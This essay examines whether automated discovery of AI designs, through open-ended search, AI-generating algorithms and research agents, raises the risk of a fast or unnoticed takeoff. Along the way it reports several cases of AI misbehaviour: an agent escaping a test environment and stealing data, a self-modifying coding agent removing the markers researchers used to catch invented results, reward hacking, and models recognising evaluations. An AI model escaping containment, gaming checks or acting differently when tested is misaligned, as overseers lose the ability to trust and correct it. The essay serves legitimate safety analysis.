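# Automated AI research and fast takeoff: is machine discovery of AI designs more dangerous than human progress?

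## What takeoff means and how AI systems are designed

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it would last, whether anyone would notice it starting, and whether the way people make AI systems affects the danger. Engineers can build a system piece by piece, understanding each one, or set up an automated process that searches for designs and keeps what works. Some researchers consider the automated route more dangerous because they worry that the process could find what matters for intelligence, improve step by step without its developers noticing, and end in a sudden rise to superhuman ability.

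### What people write and what training fills in

Nearly every prominent AI system today is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with thousands to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. People write the architecture, which is the layout of the arithmetic (how many layers it has and which layer feeds which). They also write the learning rule, the procedure for changing the weights when the network does badly. Training, rather than a person, sets the weights. It usually starts from random values and adjusts them by applying the learning rule over and over to data or experience.

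In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the example of a program that plays Pac-Man. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can.) The engineers' code feeds the screen's pixels into the network, reads out a move, and repeats this until the game ends. The learning rule then adjusts the weights slightly to make the moves that earned points more likely. After enough games the network plays well, although no engineer wrote code for when to chase the ghosts and when to run.

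This setup contains two algorithms. The *outer algorithm* is the process that searches for or trains a system, such as the learning code for Pac-Man. The *inner algorithm* is the resulting system, such as the player that turns pixels into moves. Any programmer can read the outer algorithm, but the inner algorithm is a file of numbers, and working out what strategy they encode is a research field of its own.

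Evolution has the same two layers, with natural selection as the outer algorithm and the brain as the inner one. Byrnes thinks this comparison misleads people about AI. He instead compares the genome to the engineers' code, learning within a lifetime to training, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained player. In his comparison, the only counterpart to natural selection is the engineers, who write the learning algorithm and know how it works. Automated discovery would take over some or all of that work.

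### Two kinds of automated discovery

*Automated discovery* means finding AI designs by a machine process instead of human researchers. Mild forms are routine. For example, a program tries many values for a few settings, such as the number of layers or the size of each weight change, and keeps the best combination. The design still comes from humans, and they can read it. Byrnes contrasts this with a search that acts as "lead designer" and determines what the inner algorithm is and how it works. That algorithm might then contain its own learning system, and the engineers might not know about it.

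*Open-ended search*, a process that keeps generating new designs and new challenges without a fixed end point, can go a long way in that direction. Ordinary training pushes towards a target, such as a higher score. An open-ended search typically keeps a varied stock of designs, alters some of them, and may keep a variant because it does something new, even if it is no better at any task anyone cares about yet. The reasoning is that such a variant may later lead to a useful design. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm long before they helped any animal fly. Quanta Magazine (2019) described a system built on this principle that mastered two video games at which popular machine-learning methods had failed.

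In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) proposes the most ambitious version, an *AI-generating algorithm* that itself learns how to produce general AI. He contrasts this with the "manual" path, on which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then somehow combine them. The algorithm would learn the architecture, the learning rule and the training environments, all of which people supply in the Pac-Man case. Clune favours the idea, but expects that it would probably produce a complex machine "whose inner workings we do not understand". In the Pac-Man case, engineers can read the procedure that made the player, though not the player itself. With an AI-generating algorithm, they might be unable to read the learning procedure either.

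A *research agent*, by contrast, is a language-model system (a network trained to produce text, including computer code) that proposes, codes, runs and evaluates AI experiments. Given a training program, it might suggest a change to the learning rule, write the change, launch a training run, compare the result with the previous best, and keep or discard the edit. An engineer can inspect the resulting code line by line, but this offers little protection if the agent produces code faster than people can read it. The weights that come from running the code are as opaque as any others.

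The two kinds can be combined. Some evolutionary searches now use a language model to propose the variations, so an open-ended process produces readable programs. Safety depends on how much of the result people can understand, which they can't tell from the name of the method.

### Fast, discontinuous, unnoticed

A *hard* (or fast) takeoff lasts days to months, too short for institutions to respond, and a *soft* takeoff takes years or longer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped popularize these terms, used different time ranges. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on the subject, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, warns that people have given these terms overlapping and shifting meanings.

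Much of the confusion about takeoff comes from treating fast, discontinuous and unnoticed progress as the same thing. Progress is *fast* when it takes little time, *discontinuous* when it jumps far above the earlier trend, whatever that trend was, and *unnoticed* when the people running the project do not realise how far it has gone.

Growth can be very fast without being sudden or unobserved. When bacteria in a dish double every twenty minutes and a microbiologist counts them, each count lies on the same curve as the last. AI has so far shown a milder form of this fast growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. That is an increase in the rate of improvement, which is different from a sudden jump in ability.

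The atomic bomb was a discontinuous advance, even though the Manhattan Project took years and its scientists knew what they were waiting for. The explosive power of a single weapon jumped far beyond anything before it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the bomb to explain why such jumps happen. A fission chain reaction requires several breakthroughs at once, so there are no half-working versions along the way. Aircraft also made a jump, in part because so few people were working on flight that one small team could make several of the advances in quick succession. Most technologies improve more gradually because they consist of many small inventions, and a version that lacks a few of them still works somewhat. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows, and the arquebus, the musket and the rifle each improved on what came before.

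Steady progress can go unnoticed. If an AI system rose over several years from the general ability of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee, its developers might think it stupid throughout. Bostrom himself suggests that people who regard every system below human level as "stupid" may miss real gains among them. Measurement should prevent that, but it can fall behind. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

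Evidence for one of these properties is therefore not evidence for the others. If nobody notices a slow rise, there is still time to find the mistake, but a very fast rise might leave no time to respond even if people see it happening. The argument that automated discovery is especially dangerous relies on some combination of the three properties, and it needs separate evidence for each one it relies on.

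### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect explosive progress. Suppose a machine far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

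The argument concerns a loop called *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. Authors differ over how much of the work AI must do for the term to apply. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it even when people still do almost everything, and even when the gains soon fizzle out. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." People can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

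*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that Good's loop gives a reason to expect very rapid progress once AI surpasses people at research, but no reason on its own to expect a jump before then. AI that speeds up research a little should come before AI that speeds it up a lot. An argument for a jump must also assume a threshold below which self-improvement dies out and above which it sustains itself.

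Bostrom put the question of speed into a formula:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

The left side is the rate at which a system's intelligence *I* changes over time. *O* is optimisation power, the effort going into making the system more intelligent. *R* is *recalcitrance*, Bostrom's word for how much effort a given increase in intelligence takes.

In an invented example, human level is 0 points and "far beyond human" is 100. If the developers supply 10 units of effort a month and each point takes 5 units, the system gains 2 points a month, which gives a soft takeoff lasting 50 months. With twenty times the effort, the system gains 40 points a month, which gives a hard takeoff lasting two and a half months. Cutting the effort needed per point to a twentieth, while the developers still supply 10 units a month, has the same result. A hard takeoff can therefore come from more effort, an easier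 problem, or a combination of the two.

Research effort could grow because success attracts money and staff, and a capable AI adds its own labour to theirs. The problem could also become easier if researchers found the one insight they still lacked, or if a project could raise performance simply by buying far more hardware.

When the AI contributes its own labour, effort grows with its intelligence. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) models effort as a fixed amount from people plus an amount proportional to intelligence, *I*. Suppose that people still supply 10 units a month and each point of intelligence adds half a unit. The last two rows of the table show the results, first with constant recalcitrance and then with recalcitrance that rises as the system improves.

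| Case | Effort per month (*O*) | Effort per point (*R*) | Time to gain 100 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 10 | 5 | 50 months |
| Twenty times the effort | 200 | 5 | 2.5 months |
| A problem twenty times easier | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 months |
| AI adds effort, difficulty constant | 10 + 0.5 × *I* | 5 | about 18 months |
| AI adds effort, difficulty rises | 10 + 0.5 × *I* | 5 + 0.25 × *I* | 50 months |

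With constant recalcitrance, the growth is exponential. After about seven months the AI contributes more than the people do, a point Bostrom calls the *crossover*. The first 100 points take about a year and a half, which is too long for a hard takeoff, but the next 100 take only six months. In the bottom row, the AI still adds more effort as it improves, but the effort needed for each point rises just fast enough to cancel this help, so progress stays at 2 points a month indefinitely. Difficulty might plausibly rise like this because, as Benthall suggests, a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each of the rest.

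The formula does not show which row is realistic. Benthall complains that Bostrom supplies no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance, and *Superintelligence 6* treats the equation as true by definition. The equation is useful for organizing a prediction, since anyone who predicts a hard takeoff has to say whether effort or recalcitrance will change, by how much, and why.

AI now does some of the work of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In an outside assessment, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI assistance (summarised in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

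## The argument that automated discovery is more dangerous than human design

Jeff Clune's 2019 paper on AI-generating algorithms argues that more researchers should work on automated discovery, but also that it is the more dangerous way to build AI.

### The manual path and the automated path

Clune divides the manual path into two phases, discovering the building blocks of intelligence and then combining them. One block is attention, which lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Others include kinds of memory and ways of exploring unfamiliar surroundings. Most machine-learning papers introduce or refine just one block. Clune lists dozens, calls the list very partial, and asks how many essential blocks nobody has invented yet.

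Clune thinks people rarely mention the second phase, although it may be the harder one. Twenty blocks with three variants each allow about 3.5 billion combinations, and a variant may work well with one block but badly with another. If the machine fails, its builders must work out which of its many opaque parts caused the failure. The successful attempts he cites combined roughly six to thirteen blocks. He suspects the full job would need something like the Apollo programme, while research culture rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year.

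On the automated path, an algorithm learns the building blocks and how they fit together. Clune's version has three "pillars". The first is a search for architectures, in which a program trains many layouts and keeps those that learn well.

The second pillar is learning the learning algorithm itself, usually called meta-learning. In one method, a network with an internal memory is trained on many small tasks, and its weights stay fixed during each one. If each task is a new maze, the network can only do well by using its memory to keep track of where it has been and adjust its route. Between mazes, an outer algorithm changes the weights to make the network faster at solving mazes it has never seen, and through these changes the network acquires a method of learning that no person wrote.

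The third pillar, which Clune considers the hardest and least studied, is generating the environments in which the AI learns. He and his colleagues made an early attempt called POET, which paired simulated obstacle courses with networks that control a walking robot. POET begins with one network and an easy course. Once the network crosses the course well enough, POET makes a slightly altered copy of the course, with a wider gap for example, and tests all the current networks on it. It discards the new course if it is far too hard for every network or too easy for any of them. Otherwise, a copy of the best network starts training on the new course, while the older pairs keep training. When a network stopped improving on its own course, one trained on another course could often replace it and do much better. But POET could only produce obstacle courses, and Clune wants a generator that could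 produce any environment.

Clune argues that a search for intelligence fails if it rewards intelligence directly. He borrows the example of trying to breed intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so the test could not pick out the promising ones. He therefore prefers an open-ended search, which needs no definition or measure of general intelligence, and trusts that people will recognize it when it appears. This makes the search easier to set up, but it also leaves developers without a measure they could have used to tell how far the search had progressed.

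Clune's main evidence that automated discovery can work is evolution, a simple process without foresight that produced the human mind. He calls learning as much as possible the only approach that is certain to work, because it already has. But this shows only that one such process succeeded, given a whole planet and billions of years, and Clune concedes that the computation involved was "unfathomable". Nobody knows whether a version exists that needs little enough computation for people to run. He guesses, with high uncertainty, that the automated path will reach general AI before the manual one, partly because it can readily use more computing power as that becomes available.

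### Clune's warning

An AI-generating algorithm is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in something more intelligent than people. Clune considers this the largest ethical concern specific to the automated path. He imagines researchers trying different ingredients for a long time with little of interest to show for it, even with a lot of computing power. Then they find the right combination, and the same amount of computing power starts an open-ended process. The scientist who started the run might be asleep when it happens. Whoever succeeds first "may not know they have finally stumbled upon the key ingredients until afterwards".

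He contrasts this with ordinary training, writing that no amount of computing power spent on recognising images, playing Go or generating text will suddenly produce something sentient. Takeoff depends on ability rather than sentience, the capacity to feel, and training on text has led to systems that now do a good deal of AI research, which weakens his contrast. But those systems took years to develop, so his narrower point still holds that ordinary training does not suddenly turn a text predictor into a general intelligence.

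Clune also expects people to have less control over what the resulting AI values. A researcher might copy the violent competition of natural evolution because it looks like a quick way to produce intelligence. If deceit and cruelty help agents survive in the simulated world, the search will select for them, even if the researcher didn't intend it. If harsh competition is the faster method, or people believe it is, some organisations will have a reason to use it despite the risk.

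His last worry is about understanding. People who build a machine piece by piece know relatively more about what each part is learning and why, whereas an automated process is more likely to leave them with one very large black box. Researchers might work out how it functions eventually, but for safety they need to understand it around the time they first produce very powerful AI. (He also raises the possibility of suffering among the simulated creatures, a serious matter but a separate one from takeoff.)

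However, Clune thinks sudden success is unlikely any time soon, and he expects to see signs of much progress first. He claims only that a large jump could happen when nobody thinks success is near. He also concedes that neural networks are already black boxes, and that bigger ones may become so hard to understand that any extra opacity from automation makes no difference.

He published anyway, although people whose opinions he respects disagreed. He believes that technology does more good than harm, though he allows that this one could be the exception. He also thinks that society can prepare better for a path it knows about, and that if this is the fastest path to general AI, somebody will take it regardless. These last two reasons support warning people, but they give much less support to his request that more researchers take up the work, since that would presumably bring the danger closer.

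### The argument in six premises

Clune describes a scenario and several worries but leaves some of the steps between them unstated. The list below reconstructs what would have to be true for automated discovery to lead to a hard takeoff that surprises its developers. The numbering and wording are not his, and he does not defend every item.

1. A search can find a general learner, a system able to learn nearly any task, that its designers do not understand.
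2. What matters for intelligence is simple enough for a search to find.
3. The search may reach it without producing near-successes first.
4. The learner learns fast enough to outrun any response.
5. Gradual improvement can go unnoticed.
6. Improvement feeds on itself, because better systems are better at making further improvements.

If intelligence depends on something simple that a search can find, the project succeeds. Fast learning would then make the new system competent before anyone could react, and self-improvement would take it from roughly human ability to far above it. The argument also requires that the developers be caught off guard, which could happen in two ways.

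Automated discovery could surprise its developers in two ways. The first is a sudden jump in capability (premise 3). For example, the best system in the run might barely get through a maze on Monday, and the run might produce a general learner on Tuesday. Even developers who carefully tested every system would be surprised, because there was nothing to find until Tuesday. The second is a gradual improvement that nobody notices (premise 5). The systems might improve a little each week for two years, with the evidence stored on the project's own disks, while the developers test for the wrong things or have stopped looking.

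The argument needs only one of these to be true. Someone who shows that a search must pass through weaker systems has ruled out the jump, but then has to show that people would recognise the weaker systems for what they are. To make up some numbers, suppose a jump has a 20 per cent chance, and that if there is no jump, there is a 30 per cent chance that the developers miss the climb. The total chance of surprise is

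$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.44,$$

more than twice the chance of a jump alone. The precautions differ as well. Better tests would help against a slow climb, but they would give no advance warning of a jump, so the developers would need to have the system securely contained before starting the run.

Two of the premises, fast learning and self-improvement, have little to do with automated discovery, since a hand-built system with both abilities would be just as alarming. To show that automation makes matters worse, the argument has to rely on the claims about poor understanding, jumps and unnoticed progress, or on some other difference between automated search and human research.

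### How human progress compares

Automated discovery seems likely to move faster than incremental human progress and to leave people with less understanding of the resulting system, fewer chances to stop, and less control over the system's goals. The difference in understanding is the easiest to exaggerate.

The engineers in the Pac-Man example can read the learning rule but not the player it produces. Their remaining advantage is knowing how the training works. They know which behaviour they rewarded, and they ought to know whether the system can go on learning once training stops. The maze-solving network shows how they could lose even that advantage. An engineer who saw that its weights were frozen might wrongly conclude that it had stopped learning. But large language models, which people designed, also learn new tasks from examples in their instructions while their weights stay fixed,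 so the difference between automated discovery and human design is one of degree.

Human researchers can take months over an idea, while an automated search can run without stopping and use as much computing power as it is given. It may also need an enormous amount. Clune himself says that the manual path uses computing power more efficiently, and that a shortage could hold the automated path back. Automated discovery might well be slower than human research until it succeeds. The danger comes afterward, when the system it has produced could begin doing research itself.

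The manual path gives people more occasions to stop. Researchers typically publish each new block in a paper that others can criticise, and if Clune is right about the second phase, the final assembly would take a huge team years, which would be hard to do by accident or in secret. Clune says a small team could begin work now on an algorithm that might produce general AI. He counts this as an advantage of the automated path, but it is a drawback for safety. People can pause an automated search after any step, but nothing in the process prompts them to, as the need to recruit another thousand engineers might on the manual path.

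The biggest difference may be control over goals. An environment generator in Clune's sense also generates the reward, the rule that defines success in each environment. People then choose only how the program sets rewards, which gives them much weaker control over what the agents learn to pursue.

Richard Socher, chief executive of Recursive, an AI company he founded with Clune and others, disagrees that self-improving AI would slip out of control. He told a conference that people at the company define both the rewards and the environments, and that he believes this gives them enough control (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*). If that is how Recursive works, people there still do some of the work that the third pillar would automate. But an example Socher gave at the same event shows why defining the reward is not enough. An AI told to raise a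 customer-satisfaction score builds a million bots that phone in and give top marks. When told that the ratings must come from real customers, it gives out a $1,000 gift certificate for every call. Human designers make this kind of mistake too, but they at least have a chance to examine each reward they write, which becomes impractical when a program invents thousands.

### Whether early failures would give a warning

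The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reviewed Clune's paper in 2019 in his newsletter on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He found the proposal natural, given how fast computing power was growing. His main concern was that it would do deliberately what safety researchers fear will happen by accident. Training may produce an inner algorithm that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which is called *mesa-optimisation*, and that goal may differ from the one its developers intended. Shah also regretted that the paper calls for safety research without suggesting how to reduce the risks.

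He doubted that the plan would be as easy as it sounded, because most of the environments would have to be simulations and he suspected that the complexity of the real world had been crucial to evolution. One reader answered with an argument from Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, that nearly all the complexity that mattered came from other organisms, which a simulation full of agents would already include. Exactly how materials break would hardly matter until the creatures started building technology. Another reader thought that a competent team with $10 million to $100 million could make a rich enough world, and pointed out that the work behind the video game Minecraft amounted to about 25 developers working for ten years.

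Nobody in this exchange had experimental evidence, so the disagreement still rests on intuition. The answer matters for safety as well as feasibility. If adequate worlds are cheap, many small groups could run such a search. If they are very expensive, only a few well-funded organisations could, and outsiders would have a better chance of tracking them.

One participant could not fit Clune's approach into any existing account of how AI development might go safely. Another agreed that the paper's scenario was grim, because general AI emerges abruptly from a huge computation, but considered it unlikely. This participant thought it more likely that the search would keep producing better learning algorithms and that people would get better at adapting them to real tasks. At some point one of these systems would try to deceive its developers and fail. The developers would notice, and would then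 fix the problem, abandon the approach or limit themselves to less capable systems.

Socher similarly describes self-improvement as "on a spectrum" and says that it will always need more computing power. Whether searches move through weaker systems first is disputed. Even if they do, the reply only rules out a sudden jump past those systems. It assumes that a system whose misbehavior is detected will come before one that can evade detection, and that the people who detect the misbehavior will address its cause.

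An incident at OpenAI gives both sides some evidence. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) describes how an agent running on the company's models escaped from a protected test environment, broke into another AI company's systems and stole data. As far as anyone has reported, the incident did not result from an open-ended search, but it was a serious failure by a system well short of superintelligence, which is the kind of warning the reply predicts. However, nobody discovered it for several days, and the shortest hard takeoffs that people worry about would be over by then.

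### Lermen's case against automated research

Much of Clune's warning about black boxes applies less to research agents, since people can read the code the agents write. Simon Lermen's 2026 preprint *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* begins its case for danger with the quantity of work that automated researchers would produce, and that case does not depend on the designs being unreadable.

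Lermen imagines 10,000 agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people working full-time could read about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that output. If the world's computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months and the number of agents grows with it, the share they could read would fall to about one millionth by September 2030. People would have to rely on summaries written by other AI systems.

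Oversight could still work despite this ratio. The head of a large laboratory does not read every notebook either, and people can pick out the most important experiments to check. But that only works if the summaries direct them to the right experiments. Lermen argues that this requires a trustworthy AI overseer, which alignment researchers have not yet produced. He also expects people to check less and less once the first few rounds look fine, as studies of other kinds of automation have found. As in the slow climb, a complete record of the improvement exists, but nobody can read it.

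He adds that automated research would speed itself up, whereas human researchers do not become smarter or faster as their field advances. In his simple model, the rate of improvement is proportional to current ability, so ability grows exponentially. This is similar to the case in the earlier table where the AI adds effort and difficulty stays constant. He acknowledges that slow experiments, limited data or ideas that become harder to find could prevent this growth.

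Lermen's most distinctive argument is that automation would help capability research more than alignment research. Capability researchers usually have a score to aim at. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a model cannot fake a correct proof, so an agent can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. Alignment researchers want properties such as honesty and a willingness to accept correction, which are hard to define and harder to score. They also face questions that no experiment settles, such as what it means for a system to be aligned.

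A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In about 1 per cent of transcripts, the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation, but probes of its internal activity detected such awareness in 29 per cent. An automated researcher rewarded for good results on alignment tests could therefore produce systems that are better at recognising tests.

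A hypothetical example shows why the imbalance matters. Suppose that, at human speed, researchers need ten years to build a dangerous system and five to learn how to control it, so they can control it five years before it exists. Now suppose automation makes capability research ten times faster and alignment research twice as fast. The dangerous system then arrives after one year and the means of control after two and a half. The world is much less safe even though both fields have sped up, because the system exists for a year and a half before anyone knows how to control it.

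The size of the imbalance is uncertain. Lermen mentions that some alignment work has benchmarks, and that Anthropic has set teams of agents to work on an open problem about how weaker overseers can supervise stronger models. The gap shrinks as people turn more of alignment into problems that can be scored. Capability research also has parts that are hard to check. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that the real obstacle to autonomous systems is verification, because AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. If he is right, automated capability research will go more slowly than Lermen fears until AI gets better at this. Still, it is easier to tell whether a model has become better at coding than whether it has become more honest, so Lermen seems right about the direction of the imbalance.

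### What Clune is doing in 2026

Clune now works on this technology commercially. He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which Socher runs, with researchers from OpenAI, Meta and elsewhere. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026) put the company's value at more than $4 billion. In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company called AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms the fastest route to superintelligence. In July it announced a computing deal, described in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS*.

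Clune told Schlak that he sees about a 10 per cent chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five. In 2019 he thought a sudden runaway process was unlikely any time soon. These claims differ slightly, since AI could start to improve itself without running away, but he clearly thinks the technology is much closer than he did then.

The company's first model, Flint, is a modest product by comparison, a coding model small enough to run on a laptop. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* reports that a small team of people and agents built it from scratch in under four months, and that an automated research system called the Eureka Machine helped with nearly every part, from the training data to the software that runs the model. This looks more like research agents working alongside engineers than like the evolving virtual worlds of the 2019 paper. If so, Lermen's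 worries about the volume of work and the neglect of alignment fit Recursive's present methods better than Clune's own story of the sleeping scientist does.

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune still warns that open-ended algorithms carry risks of their own because they are creative and can surprise people, and he writes that he has lost sleep over the question. He continues the work because he expects the benefits, such as cures for diseases and an end to poverty, to outweigh the harm. He also believes that humanity will build self-improving AI in any case, so people who care about safety should be among the builders. He made the same argument in 2019, and its weakness is still that a well-funded company devoted to the technology may bring it about sooner, leaving less time for the safety work he wants.

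His third reason is that open-ended search can make AI safer, and some methods for this already exist. Rainbow Teaming generates many different kinds of prompts to find ones that make a model misbehave. Another method has a model explore what a model can do and report surprising abilities and failures. These methods could help with the slow climb because they may find abilities that nobody thought to test for. They would help little against a jump, since they can only examine a system that already exists.

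## What automated search has discovered about AI design

The argument's first premise is that a search can find a general learner that its designers do not understand. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes considered this unlikely. His test is whether the search determines how the system learns, in a way its owners could not explain, or only tunes a design that people made. Most experiments since then fall between the two.

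### Why Byrnes expected human design to win

Byrnes based part of his case on history. Engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics, then built and tested machines, rather than breeding flying machines over many generations. He also claimed that people had directly invented and understood every learning algorithm his readers had ever heard of. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, learned through a complicated mix of methods that people wrote, except perhaps for the values of some settings.

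Byrnes then asks why people shouldn't let learning algorithms design other learning algorithms, since they already let them design image classifiers. He answers that automated design suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier can label thousands of pictures a second, so a search can try a great many versions, and nobody could write down everything that makes a patch of pixels look like a truck. He thinks learning algorithms meet neither condition. Testing one can tie up a supercomputer for weeks, or perhaps months if it has to build up a human-level understanding of the world, and its principles are few and general, such as the rule that something seen once will probably turn up again.

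He also expects a black box to run slowly. Suppose the learner needs to sort a list. A programmer can call a sorting routine that the chip executes very efficiently. A search that can only adjust a network's weights has to build the sorting out of matrix multiplications, because the computer performs nearly the same operations whatever the weights are. The result might work but take orders of magnitude longer every time it ran, in addition to the computation needed for the search. Byrnes allows that there is no slowdown where the learner needs matrix multiplication anyway, but he expects general AI to need several modules that do quite different kinds of calculation.

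The efficiency argument works against a search over weights, but it is much weaker against a search that writes ordinary code, because that search can call the sorting routine as easily as a programmer can. Byrnes was comparing human engineers with an opaque search. Research agents are neither, since they automate the work but do it roughly the way engineers do.

### Searching through menus and programs

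Neural architecture search, which Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google popularised in 2016, is the kind of tuning that Byrnes does not count, because the program can only choose among layers and connections that people have written. AutoML-Zero, a 2020 Google project, removed most of these human-designed parts. Its programs started empty, and an evolutionary search filled them with basic mathematical operations, keeping those that learned to classify small images best. The search rediscovered simple neural networks and the standard method of training them. This shows that a search can find a learning algorithm almost from scratch, although researchers had already known this one for decades.

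AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses edits proposed by language models instead of random changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. The models edit earlier programs, the evaluator scores the results, and the best correct programs join the pool used for later edits. The method also preserves some variety in the pool, for example by keeping programs of different lengths.

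In its best-known result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also sped up some of the code that trains Gemini, Google's language model, which cut total training time by about 1 per cent. Gemini models proposed the code changes, so this was a small case of AI improving the process that makes AI, though it didn't change how Gemini learns.

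People had set the goal and the evaluator, which is hard to do. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions. Google researchers also had to guide AlphaEvolve when they used it to design probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one large run that tried about 2,500 designs, starting from a naive one. To get there, the researchers first did a small run and worked out why its results on data the search had not used lagged behind the scores it was optimising. Then they launched a bigger run and fixed the new bottlenecks.

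The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Clune and others, applies the same idea to the agent itself. A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model tools and directs its work. The system rewrites that code, tests each new version on programming problems, and keeps an archive that includes some weaker versions in case they lead to better ones. One run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing between them.

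The language model's weights stayed frozen throughout, so the search improved only the software around the model. People chose the tests and the rule for picking which version to modify next. The search also showed that a high score can be misleading. When the researchers tried to reward agents for not inventing the results of tests they had never run, one version got full marks by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results.

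### Agents that design architectures

A search that can rewrite the architecture gets closer to changing the learner itself. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that worked on linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention instead keeps a running memory of fixed size, which takes much less computation, but the designer has to decide what to store and what to forget.

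In ASI-Arch, one agent proposed an architecture and wrote the code, another trained and debugged it, and a third analysed the result. A candidate's score depended equally on how well it predicted text, how well it did on benchmarks and a language model's rating of the design. ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on very small networks, then retrained the most promising designs at larger sizes. This took about 20,000 GPU-hours in all (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training). It found 105 designs that the paper calls state of the art, meaning they beat the human-designed alternatives in the same narrow family under the same conditions.

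The paper's original title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, referred to the program that beat a world champion at Go. Critics thought the title greatly exaggerated the result, and the paper's own numbers support them. The best design averaged 52.0 per cent on 14 tests of accuracy, against 51.0 for DeltaNet, the human design the search started from. On the six tests that were not used in the search, its lead was a quarter of a point. The weakest of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by less than a tenth of a point and lost to Mamba2, another human design.

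The finalists were also slower than DeltaNet. They trained at about 68 to 82 per cent of its speed, processed incoming text at little more than half its speed, and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. This penalty is much milder than Byrnes feared for black boxes, but it makes the one-point gain somewhat less impressive.

The search was not very original either. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the ideas in the 105 best designs, and it attributed 48.6 per cent to human papers, 44.8 per cent to lessons from earlier experiments and only 6.6 per cent to the system's own invention. People had given the agents a digest of about 100 papers. A later run with a digest compiled by AI did about as well, so the agents don't need people to compile the digest, though they still rely on human literature. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms, and its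 architecture search starts from the same sort of digest.

The strongest result of this kind so far comes from *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026), in which 16 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked on the problem. Each agent had a background in a different field, such as signal processing or dynamical systems, and kept private notes and read a shared record. The team had only 80 attempts, of which 63 produced a trained candidate. Each candidate received the same amount of computing power, and its score combined language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieving facts from a long text.

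The winning design adds a second memory to the baseline. The baseline stores information in a matrix and returns different contents for different queries. The new memory is a single vector that contributes the same context to every query. When the two together make a wrong prediction, the network corrects the vector first, then corrects the matrix for the error that remains.

Liu and colleagues could trace how this came about. An agent with a background in linear attention introduced the vector, building on a published idea. A second changed what the vector represents, and a third, with a background in adaptive filtering, rescaled the corrections. A later revision corrected the matrix first, which improved language modelling but hurt reasoning and retrieval. In response, a fourth agent reversed the order, which produced the winning design.

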